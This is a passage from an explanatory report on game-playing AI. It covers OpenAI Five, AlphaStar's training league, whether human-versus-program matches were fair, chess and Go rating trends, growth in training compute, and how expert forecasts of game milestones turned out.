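OpenAI responded to complaints about the small hero pool with an experiment in which training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17. The experiment covered only early training, so it doesn't show that the final program would have been as strong with 80 heroes.

Two games are also a small sample, and an unusual strategy might have beaten a program that had trained only against itself. OpenAI therefore opened the program to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, and one team won ten games in a row, which suggests that this team had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. The public games are better evidence of robustness than the OG match, though most of the teams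 were far weaker than OG.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players compete by gathering resources, building bases and commanding up to hundreds of units each. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), DeepMind began building its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, by training a separate agent for each race to predict human players' actions, then trained each agent further on games by stronger players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepMind penalized each agent for straying too far from human play.

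*AI and Wargaming* (2020) puts the agent that imitated human players at gold level, well below the top leagues. It also reports that AlphaStar reached the highest league only when its training had started from human games. In Go, by contrast, the program that started from random play soon overtook those that had learned from people.

AlphaStar's network first used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to relate the units in view to one another. An LSTM provided memory, and another component selected the units to carry out an order. Berner and colleagues note that the value function used in training also received information about the opponent that was hidden from the policy. Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar did not use search.

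Self-play can go in circles in a game like this. Suppose that an early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, that investment beats heavy defence, and that heavy defence beats an early attack. An agent that trains only against its latest self may keep switching between the three plans and never learn to cope with them all. DeepMind's solution was a league with three kinds of agent, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes:

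- **Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind wanted to become strong. They train throughout and never start again.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. Once one succeeds often enough, or has trained for long enough, the league saves a copy as a future opponent and resets the exploiter.
- **League exploiters** play against saved agents of every kind, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

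The main agents then have to learn to beat the exploiters. *AI and Wargaming* quotes DeepMind as saying that a league ran for 14 days and gave each agent up to 200 years of playing experience. These figures appear to describe the version DeepMind announced in January 2019.

### From ten wins in private to the public ladder

That version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each (Stokel-Walker, 2019, *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*). The matches took place behind closed doors. AlphaStar could play only as Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race.

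Critics objected to the match conditions almost immediately. AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. It also controlled groups of units in battle more precisely than anyone could with a mouse. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react.

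Those averages are less reassuring than they look, because a few seconds of battle can decide a game. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the research version of the game, reports that people typically make 30 to 300 actions per minute and that professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions over five-second periods, but within each period the program could use its whole allowance in a burst, with every click exactly on target.

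DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times per minute, much as the professionals did. Packt concluded that this proved AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, but the count doesn't measure how much AlphaStar could see at once or how accurately it acted. DeepMind also trained a new agent that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match. One game isn't enough to tell how much the wide view had helped, especially as MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times.

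In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a version of AlphaStar that played all three races, viewed the game through a camera, and had stricter limits on its actions that DeepMind had worked out with TLO. Without such limits, a program could act more than 1,300 times a minute, because the game advances 22.4 steps per second. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a DeepMind paper on learning from recorded games, says that acting at every step would be unfair to humans.

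This version played anonymously on the public ranking ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It played the full game, which OpenAI Five never did. However, its opponents usually didn't know they were facing a program, so unlike the public who played OpenAI Five, they had little chance to look for its weaknesses. The ranking was also a lesser achievement than beating the world champion, and the computer scientist David Churchill, who runs StarCraft competitions for programs, said at the time that AlphaStar was not close to that level.

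### What a fair match would require

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, treat a contest as unfair if circumstances that shouldn't affect the game substantially favour one side. They list seven respects in which a person and a program can differ:

- **Input:** the information each side receives, and in what form.
- **Output:** the actions available, and how quickly and precisely each side can carry them out.
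- **Experience:** how much each side has played.
- **Knowledge:** prepared material such as opening books or tables of estimated values.
- **Compute:** the computing power each side has.
- **Psychology:** nerves, fatigue and other states that affect performance.
- **Common sense:** knowledge of the wider world, for example that dragons are usually dangerous.

How a program receives information and how it carries out its actions both make a large difference in StarCraft II and Dota 2, but matter little in board and card games. A poker program gains almost nothing from receiving the cards as data or from not having to push chips across a table, so the results of DeepStack and Libratus need little adjustment for these factors.

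| | OpenAI Five against OG, April 2019 | AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exact data on all visible units at once | Exact data on all visible units at once |
| Output | No mouse; average reaction time of 217 ms | No mouse; average delay of 350 ms, with precise bursts of actions |
| Experience | 180 days of training in many parallel games | Up to 200 years of play per agent |
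| Knowledge | Estimates for every pairing of teams; scripted purchases | Training on human games |

The two matches were similar in the remaining three respects. The programs had used enormous computing power in training and couldn't get nervous, while the people knew far more about the world.

Critics of OpenAI Five focused on its input and output. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that called its advantages "basically cheating", because a person has to click on units one at a time to learn what the program receives all at once. They also cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who was positive about the project overall but noticed that the program interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. Berner and colleagues reply that the program received only information a player could obtain, and that its reaction time was close to the typical human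 250 milliseconds. They wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and producing images for every training game would have required many times more computing. They don't believe the differences significantly biased the comparison with human players.

That last claim is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large team fights, where exact data and instant coordination are most useful. But these advantages can't explain the whole result. The program already had direct access to game data and reaction times of about 200 milliseconds when it lost to professional teams in August 2018. It must have improved in other ways before it beat OG, and Berner and colleagues describe some of them, such as avoiding fights and gathering resources when it was behind. The match is therefore fairly good evidence that the program beat humans at strategy in a reduced version of Dota 2,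 though it doesn't show whether the program would have won at human speed and precision.

AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa is weaker evidence of strategic skill, because controlling units in battle was its most obvious strength and also the ability its interface helped most. One commentator cited by Canaan and colleagues defends the win by arguing that a system meant for real-world problems should exploit its advantages. That is a good reason to value the technology, but it doesn't make the match a test of strategy. The Grandmaster ranking is a better test because AlphaStar earned it using a camera and with tighter limits on its actions, though its opponents were weaker than the world's best players.

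Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest between a person and a program can be completely fair, since only another human with a human life history would match the person in all seven respects. They don't think researchers should therefore require programs to play from pixels and use robot arms, because work on strategy would then have to wait until others had solved vision and robotics. Which differences matter depends on the claim being made. For example, unequal reaction times weaken a claim about strategy, while a claim about how quickly a program learns depends on how much experience it has had.

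## How fast progress was, and what it cost

Measuring how fast game-playing programs improved requires ratings from well before a champion's defeat and from after it, because the defeat itself only provides a date. Judging what that speed means for AI also requires counting the computing power, practice and staff behind each gain. Chess and Go have the longest records.

### Chess gained about 50 points a year

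The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used the association's lists and several others, and found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A program with a 50-point lead should score about 57% against its rival, so each year's best program was typically only a little better than the previous year's.

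The research group AI Impacts has looked for breaks in trends like this one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a break in years of progress that arrived early:

discontinuity = gain / previous gain per year − years taken

Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine raises it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity above 10 years as substantial and one above 100 as large.

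AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most notable one, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. At 50 points a year, those four years plus the year's expected progress make a gain of about 250 points. However, the Swedish association had just moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Without those points, the discontinuity shrinks to about a year and a half. Grace links the rest to a new program, Deep Rybka 3, because ratings also jumped at about the same time on other lists that had not changed their hardware.

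Chess progressed more steadily than many technologies. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, though it chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. AlphaZero isn't on the Swedish list, but including it would hardly change the trend, because its lead of about 52 points over Stockfish in the longer match equals one year of progress at the old rate.

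### Go gained about one stone a year

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game begins.

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early evidence is rough because programs seldom entered human tournaments before they began playing on internet servers, and some of the older figures are informed guesses by people in the field. Progress was also uneven. The Ing Challenge offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during a separate three-year period.

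The later figures are better. The program Zen gained nearly one rank a year on KGS, a popular Go server, between 2009 and 2013. Zen reached 5 dan in fast games in June 2011 and in slower ones in January 2012, according to a forum thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Zen reached 6 dan in 2012 in games with 15 seconds per move. In March 2012 it beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional 9 dan, first with five handicap stones and then with four.

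The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the highest rank on KGS then rose more slowly for a few years before another burst of progress around the end of 2015.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion, from some time before 1987 until 2017. The start date is based on early guesses. She bases the end date on AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017 and on a newer version that, by October, was winning 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him. Even if the May version would have won only a little over 11% of the games in a long series against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half.

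Progress on Atari looks much faster by comparison. Brundage observes that programs' median score was close to the human reference only around 2014 and 2015, then rose well above it. But programs did not reach the human reference on the last few games until Agent57 in 2020.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. In January 2016, he wrote that it was evidence that new ideas can make capabilities leap instead of improving smoothly. In a 2021 written debate with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength while adding little to existing AI techniques, and that small technical advances could therefore produce large gains in capability.

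Silver and colleagues had written that people expected such a win to be at least a decade away. Yudkowsky treated this expectation as a claim about the trend in progress, but experts can misjudge a trend and then be surprised by a program that follows it.

Christiano replied that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, so a serious effort could make fast progress. He estimated that the program that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. One of those stones came from using more computing power during play, and the rest roughly matched the field's pace of one stone a year. He granted that later versions did not fit that pace.

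The server ranks and handicap games allow a rough check. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts match results to one scale, counting a four-stone handicap as 3½ ranks and a professional 9 dan as an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, Zen was at about 5½ dan in March 2012, when it beat Takemiya, a professional 9 dan, with a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, also a 9 dan, without a handicap in March 2016. That is a gain of at least 3½ ranks in four years, close to the old rate.

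The rate of progress looks very different when measured in Elo ratings. The next table uses DeepMind's ratings and Christiano's estimate that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. Crazy Stone was among the strongest programs before AlphaGo. DeepMind tested a later version, but the table follows Christiano in treating its level as the 2012 level.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain, in years at the old rate | Years taken | Years ahead of trend |
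|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 | 1,929 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No single step reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but together they put AlphaGo Zero nearly 11 years ahead. If Crazy Stone's rating dates from 2015 instead, the first step alone is about six years. These figures are not from AI Impacts, which did not include Go among its case studies.

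Christiano made a similar calculation for the strongest version and also arrived at 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because ratings based on a program's games against related programs tend to exaggerate differences at the top. After going back and forth, he settled on about ten years, which he conceded was a lot more than the five he had first suggested.

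The choice of scale matters a great deal. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could pick stones in hindsight because they make the curve look smooth, and he considered Elo the obvious measure. Christiano answered that he was only using "stone" as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. Both have a point. Professional ranks are close together, so a scale of ranks makes the hardest gains look small. It also ends at 9 dan, so it can't show the lead of a program far beyond the best human.

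Ratings from a public server where Go programs play one another provide some evidence that doesn't depend on DeepMind. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings, which rose slowly until 2012 and made a big jump on the full-sized board in 2016, when deep learning arrived. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, the years in dispute. On the small 9-by-9 board, Yamashita found that improvement was very hard to achieve.

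Other programs were improving with neural networks before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked at 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Zen had reached 8 dan by June, according to the forum thread *Zen gets 8 dan on KGS, while CrazyStone run on phone get* (2016), though by then its developers could have read DeepMind's paper. Even without DeepMind, Go programs would probably have become much stronger in the next few years.

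The record up to the Lee Sedol match gives Yudkowsky's ten-year claim little support, but the two years after the Fan Hui match support it better. In those two years AlphaGo gained about 2,000 points, which would have taken ten years at the old rate, and most of that gain came after it was already stronger than any human player.

When AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, it gained about one year on the trend. Chess programmers had been refining their engines against each other for decades, while most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. This fits Christiano's view that large jumps happen in neglected fields and become rare once a technology matters enough to attract steady investment. But the comparison can't separate the effect of investment from two other possible causes. Programmers could write a decent evaluation function for chess by hand but had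 never managed it for Go, so a network that learned to evaluate positions could improve Go programs far more. Strong chess programs also draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together.

### What AlphaGo's hardware bought

Brundage, writing shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, argued that observers should account for the hardware, data and effort behind AlphaGo's success before calling it a leap. His main evidence was DeepMind's own study of how AlphaGo's strength varied with the hardware it ran on. Hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. The weakest configuration was only slightly better than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen.

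These are some of the ratings that Silver and colleagues reported, at two seconds per move:

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The match against Fan Hui used the configuration in the fourth row, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, as computer-go.info also records. Brundage emphasises the largest configuration instead, but the difference hardly matters because their ratings are only 28 points apart.

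A bigger problem for Brundage's argument is that more than half of the total gain, 557 points out of 987, came from adding a second graphics processor to a single machine. Presumably the 48 ordinary processors had sat idle much of the time while one chip ran the networks. With two graphics processors, AlphaGo was already about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Moving from one machine with eight of them to the cluster that played Fan Hui added another 250 points, which is a little over a year's progress at the old rate and a small part of AlphaGo's lead.

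Brundage was right that the comparison wasn't on equal hardware, because Crazy Stone used no graphics processors. It is debatable whether that was a handicap. A program without neural networks has little use for such chips, so AlphaGo's ability to use them was part of the advance. An earlier change in software had also made hardware more useful. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Extra hardware began to help again when programmers adopted a form of Monte Carlo tree search that could spread its work over many processors.

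Even before AlphaGo, better hardware accounted for around half of the steady improvement in both Go and chess, by Grace's very uncertain estimates. In Go, doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels of play. In chess, according to an older estimate, a sixfold increase in speed let a program look one level deeper, which added about 200 points for weaker programs and less for stronger ones.

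Brundage also suggested that if hardware alone can carry one program from amateur to professional level, human players may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, and a project begun ten or twenty years later might have crossed it all at once. This is consistent with Grace's estimate of more than 30 years, because her range starts with beginners and even a modest band takes a long time to cross at one stone a year. A large project can cover the last part quickly by using several years' worth of hardware growth at once.

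Brundage's points about data and effort have held up less consistently. AlphaGo had learned from human games on KGS, and he wondered how much it depended on them. A year and a half later, AlphaGo Zero settled the question by outperforming AlphaGo without using any human games. DeepMind's effort was certainly unusual, with 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, several of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two on darkforest. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its Atari program to Go and got the same result.

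AlphaGo soon needed less hardware to play. Andy Okun, who reported from the summit where it played Ke Jie, writes that this version used a tenth of the computation of the one that beat Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with one of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind was now putting far more of the computing power into training.

### The growth of training compute

*AI and Compute* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) estimated how much arithmetic was used to train the best-known AI systems. For the largest ones, the total had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, Krizhevsky's winning entry in the ImageNet contest, and AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts on a chip double every two years, would have given about a sevenfold increase over the same period. Laboratories made up the difference by using more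 chips, running them for longer and choosing types better suited to neural networks.

A game program was therefore the highest point on the most widely quoted curve in AI, and it made the curve steeper. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who founded the research group Epoch AI, studied a larger set of systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,000-fold over the five years OpenAI had studied, instead of 300,000-fold. By Epoch's estimates, AlphaGo Zero took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released three years later. AlphaGo Zero was an outlier for its date, so ending the trend with it made growth look too fast.

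*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute, on a scale that one researcher could afford. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board made of hexagons, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Once a program had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was close to perfect. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9-by-9 board needed about 2,400 times as much as a 5-by-5 one.

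Jones also found that a program could use more computing in training to make up for less search during play, or the reverse. Ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum. DeepMind appears to have made a similar trade in the time between the Lee Sedol and Ke Jie matches.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) examined historical progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. Performance rose by steady amounts only because computing power grew exponentially.

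In games, the appearance of sharply diminishing returns comes partly from how Elo works. A rating difference of d multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(d/400). If each doubling of compute adds 100 points, it multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The same results therefore show slow, steady growth in Elo but rapid growth in the odds. Grace points out more generally that progress that is slowing on one measure is always speeding up on another.

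But regardless of the scale, a laboratory that wants the same yearly gain in Elo from hardware alone has to multiply its computing power every year. It can do that for a while by increasing its budget faster than chips improve, as the leading laboratories did in these years, but the gains continue at that rate only as long as the budget keeps growing.

### How much practice the agents needed

People can't gain experience this way. This table shows how long some of the training runs from earlier sections would take as continuous play at normal speed.

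| Agent | Practice |
|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 39 days |
| Agent57, Skiing | 41 years |
| Point-goal navigation agent trained with DD-PPO | 80 years |
| AlphaStar, one agent in the league, January 2019 | up to 200 years |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years |

The figure for OpenAI Five's training comes from OpenAI itself. A professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would have a little over four years of continuous play, so the program had about 10,000 times as much practice. The human tester whose scores were compared with DQN's had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had trained on each for over 900 hours.

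The gap is smaller in Go. Someone who plays ten games a day for 20 years plays 73,000 games. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 67 times as many, and the larger version played about 400 times as many.

These ratios compare people who were new only to the game with systems that started with no knowledge of the world. A person new to an Atari game already knows that balls bounce, that ladders are for climbing and that a key probably opens a door. DQN had to learn what it needed from pixels and a score. If childhood counted as practice, the ratios would be much lower for Atari but would hardly change for Dota 2. Even so, the size of the gap shows how much these methods depended on simulators, since nobody could have collected 80 years of experience with one robot in real buildings.

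Later research sharply reduced the amount of practice needed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that practised for only two hours per game, the same as the human tester. Its median score over 26 games was slightly above the human reference, and it performed nearly as well as DQN had with 500 times as much data. Three changes accounted for most of the improvement. The most important was extra training that taught the learned model to predict what the next screens would look like. In the five-square maze, this would be like learning the layout on the first run and then practising routes in one's head.

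The 26 games exclude the hardest ones. On the full set of 57, MEME needed about 390 million frames per game to pass the human reference score on all of them. That is still 75 days of continuous play per game, though Agent57 had used about 200 times as many frames.

In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned to play the building game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and practised inside its own learned simulation instead of interacting with the game during training. It obtained diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, in fewer than 1% of its attempts, but it still did better than an earlier OpenAI agent trained on about 100 times as much recorded play. Atari researchers also now train agents on much less play. The 2026 study of batch normalisation used 5 million frames per game, or about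 23 hours of play.

An agent that learns from less experience does not necessarily use less computation. An agent with two hours of data goes over it many more times, and a learned simulation also takes computation to run. But the computation needed to reach a given level of skill has fallen too. David Wu's Go program KataGo (2019) improved on the AlphaZero procedure and reached a comparable level with about a fiftieth of the computation that similar programs had needed. The computation used to first reach a milestone is therefore a poor guide to how much the same skill will take a few years later.

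### Separating better methods from bigger budgets

AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone was about 3,250 points. The old trend would have added 1,100 points in the five and a half years since 2012, perhaps half of them from ordinary hardware improvements. Christiano estimates that extra computing power during play added another 400 or so. That leaves about 1,750 points to be explained by better methods, more training and a larger team.

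Better methods account for a good share of the remainder. DeepMind's two changes to the network design were together worth about 1,200 points in its tests. One can't simply subtract that figure from the rest, since the gain from each change depends on the others. Finding the designs also took many training runs that only a rich laboratory could pay for. Still, a bigger budget spent on the programs of 2012 would not have produced AlphaGo Zero. At 100 points or less per doubling of computing power, an extra 1,750 points would have required at least 17 doublings, or more than 100,000 times the computing power.

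The speed of AlphaGo's rise is poor evidence about the speed of AI progress in general. A well-funded team took a technique that had already succeeded in image recognition and applied it to Go, which a few dozen people had been working on. The team quickly made several years' worth of gains that had been neglected. In chess, where others had already made such gains, the same technique improved the best rating by about a year's worth of progress. The growth in training compute is more informative, because laboratories were also increasing compute for image and language systems. Even on Epoch's corrected figures, training compute was doubling about four times as fast as under Moore's law.

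## What experts and forecasters expected

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui impressed people partly because it came sooner than they had expected. How strong that surprise is as evidence depends on who made the forecasts, how they made them, and whether similar forecasters were accurate about other tasks.

### Forecasts for Go

The usual example of a surprised expert is Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* that a computer win over a top professional was about a decade away. When Silver and colleagues announced AlphaGo's win over a professional, they also wrote that this had been thought to be at least a decade away.

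Other specialists expected a shorter wait. Brundage recalls that at a conference in 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a simpler form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. At about the same time, according to the game-AI specialist Alex Champandard, experts at a gathering in his field generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Coulom and Bowling may not have disagreed much, if Coulom was thinking of the small teams that then worked on Go and Bowling was thinking of a large laboratory.

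The most accurate forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. He was one year off by Brundage's count, or two if the crossing came with the Ke Jie match of 2017, as Grace dates it. He was also somewhat lucky, because programs' ranks rose more slowly in the following years. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

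AlphaGo surprised some experts, including people who knew computer Go very well. But Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts in general had expected, and he thought claims that they had expected a long wait were based on selected opinions and unscientific polls.

Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage made his own forecast. DeepMind had tested how AlphaGo's playing strength varied with the number of graphics processors at two seconds per move, and he extrapolated the results to the equivalent of about five minutes per move. This gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's level, and he thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. The version that won was rated 3,739. However, DeepMind had also enlarged and retrained the networks, so the win doesn't show that more time per move would have been enough by itself.

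### What the 2016 survey asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a systematic survey conducted two months after the Lee match. The 352 respondents were 21% of the researchers contacted, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Besides questions about the distant future, the survey asked about 32 narrower tasks. Respondents expected 20 of these to become feasible within ten years, and Grace and colleagues thought these near-term predictions would help show how reliable individual experts were.

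AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. One group of respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other group gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. This table shows the median answers for the seven game-playing tasks, with the first group's answers counted from mid-2016.

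| Task | 50% chance by | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | mid-2019 | 70% |
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | mid-2020 | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | mid-2021 | 70% |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | mid-2021 | 40% |
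| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | end of 2024 | 10% |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | mid-2026 | 50% |
| Match a novice on a random computer game after ten minutes of play | mid-2026 | 25% |

Respondents who named a year for a given probability should have given answers consistent with those who named a probability for a given year, and for the task of playing all Atari games they did. For the Go task, the first group gave even odds within eight and a half years, while the second gave a 10% chance within ten. Chance may explain part of the gap, because each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks and some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across both groups. But in most of the survey, the first group's answers were usually more optimistic. A statement such as "experts expected this by 2021" therefore depends on which question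 the experts answered.

### How the game forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked in February 2023 whether each of the 32 tasks had been achieved. He used the first group's forecasts for the five and a half years after the survey and allowed one more year, because a laboratory might need that long to complete a feasible task. He judged that poker was the only one of the seven game-playing tasks that had been achieved.

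AI reached the poker milestone at roughly the predicted time. Libratus beat specialists in the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table in 2019. But the main event of the World Series of Poker usually seats nine or ten players at a table, and even an excellent player needs luck to win it, so the prediction was roughly right only if "well enough to win" is read generously.

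AlphaStar's StarCraft II results came close to the forecast date but did not meet the description of the task. In October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is far short of beating the best players half the time. It also received data about the units in view instead of video of the screen. The first group had given the task a 90% chance of being achieved by mid-2026, which has now passed.

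The forecasts missed most clearly on Angry Birds, a game in which players use a catapult to knock down structures made of blocks. An annual contest for programs has the same goal as the survey question. The first group gave the task a 90% chance by mid-2022. The second gave it a 90% chance within ten years, higher than for any other game-playing task. In February 2023, Levermore marked it as not achieved. Still, a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. If no leading laboratory made a serious attempt, the contest results are weak evidence of what such a laboratory could have built in a year.

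Two of the tasks were hard because they limited how much a system could practice. According to the survey's Go question, AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his lifetime. AlphaGo Zero later trained on 4.9 million games, still about 100 times Lee's total. EfficientZero practiced Atari games for two hours, six times the limit, though it was compared with a professional tester instead of the novice that the survey required. Levermore counted neither task as achieved.

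Playing a random computer game is the only one of the seven tasks that requires a general system. The program may train on other games beforehand, but then has ten minutes to learn a randomly chosen one. Respondents didn't think this was especially far off. The first group gave it the same dates as beating testers at every Atari game, which a collection of separately trained networks could do. The second group thought it was half as likely as the Atari task to be achieved within ten years.

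### One Atari result, two verdicts

The first group gave a 10% chance that beating professional testers on all Atari games would be feasible by 2021, and 50% by 2026. In 2020, Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 standard Atari games, but it is hard to decide whether this met the forecast's condition.

Grace, who led the survey, considered the wording point by point and concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. The human scores for at least 49 of the games came from professional testers, and the rest probably met a similar standard. Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge in any ordinary sense. The difficulty was the word "all", because the Atari 2600 has hundreds of games. Grace noted that Bellemare and colleagues had picked most of the 57 without favouring easy ones, and she thought a well-funded laboratory could probably handle the others within the extra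 year that "feasible" allows.

Grace's weakest assumption is that methods developed on these 57 games would have worked as well on others. She considered that they might not, but she didn't think this would add more than a year of work.

Three years later, Levermore marked the same task as not achieved. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey also treated it as a task for the future. TIME (2024) lists "all Atari games" among the milestones that respondents gave better than even odds of happening within the next ten years. Either many researchers took "all" literally or they didn't think of Agent57 when they answered.

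If Grace is right, the experts were too cautious here, but not by enough to discredit them. Even if forecasts for 32 tasks were well calibrated, about three of the tasks should be achieved before the date by which experts gave them a 10% chance.

### Brundage's forecasts

Brundage tried to predict Atari scores from their past trend. In April 2016 he plotted the best mean and median human-normalised scores and extended them, once as a straight line and once as exponential growth. A month later he predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. Brundage reports that two new DeepMind papers had median scores in that range, one near the bottom and the other near the top.

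In January 2017 he published a longer list, this time with a confidence level for each forecast. One forecast, at 70%, was that Atari agents would learn with less computing power, but he didn't say how much less. The table shows his other forecasts about video games and mazes:

| Forecast | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% at the end of 2017 | 80% | Right: 434% |
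| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% at the end of 2017 | 60% | Right: about 1,700% |
| More than 120% of the tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017 | 70% | Wrong: reached in 2018 |
| Mean and median above 120% on Labyrinth by the end of 2017 | 60% | Wrong: mean of about 106% |
| Deep learning in one of the top three programs in the yearly StarCraft contest | 60% | Wrong |
| A professional StarCraft player beaten by a program by the end of 2018 | 50% | Right: December 2018 |

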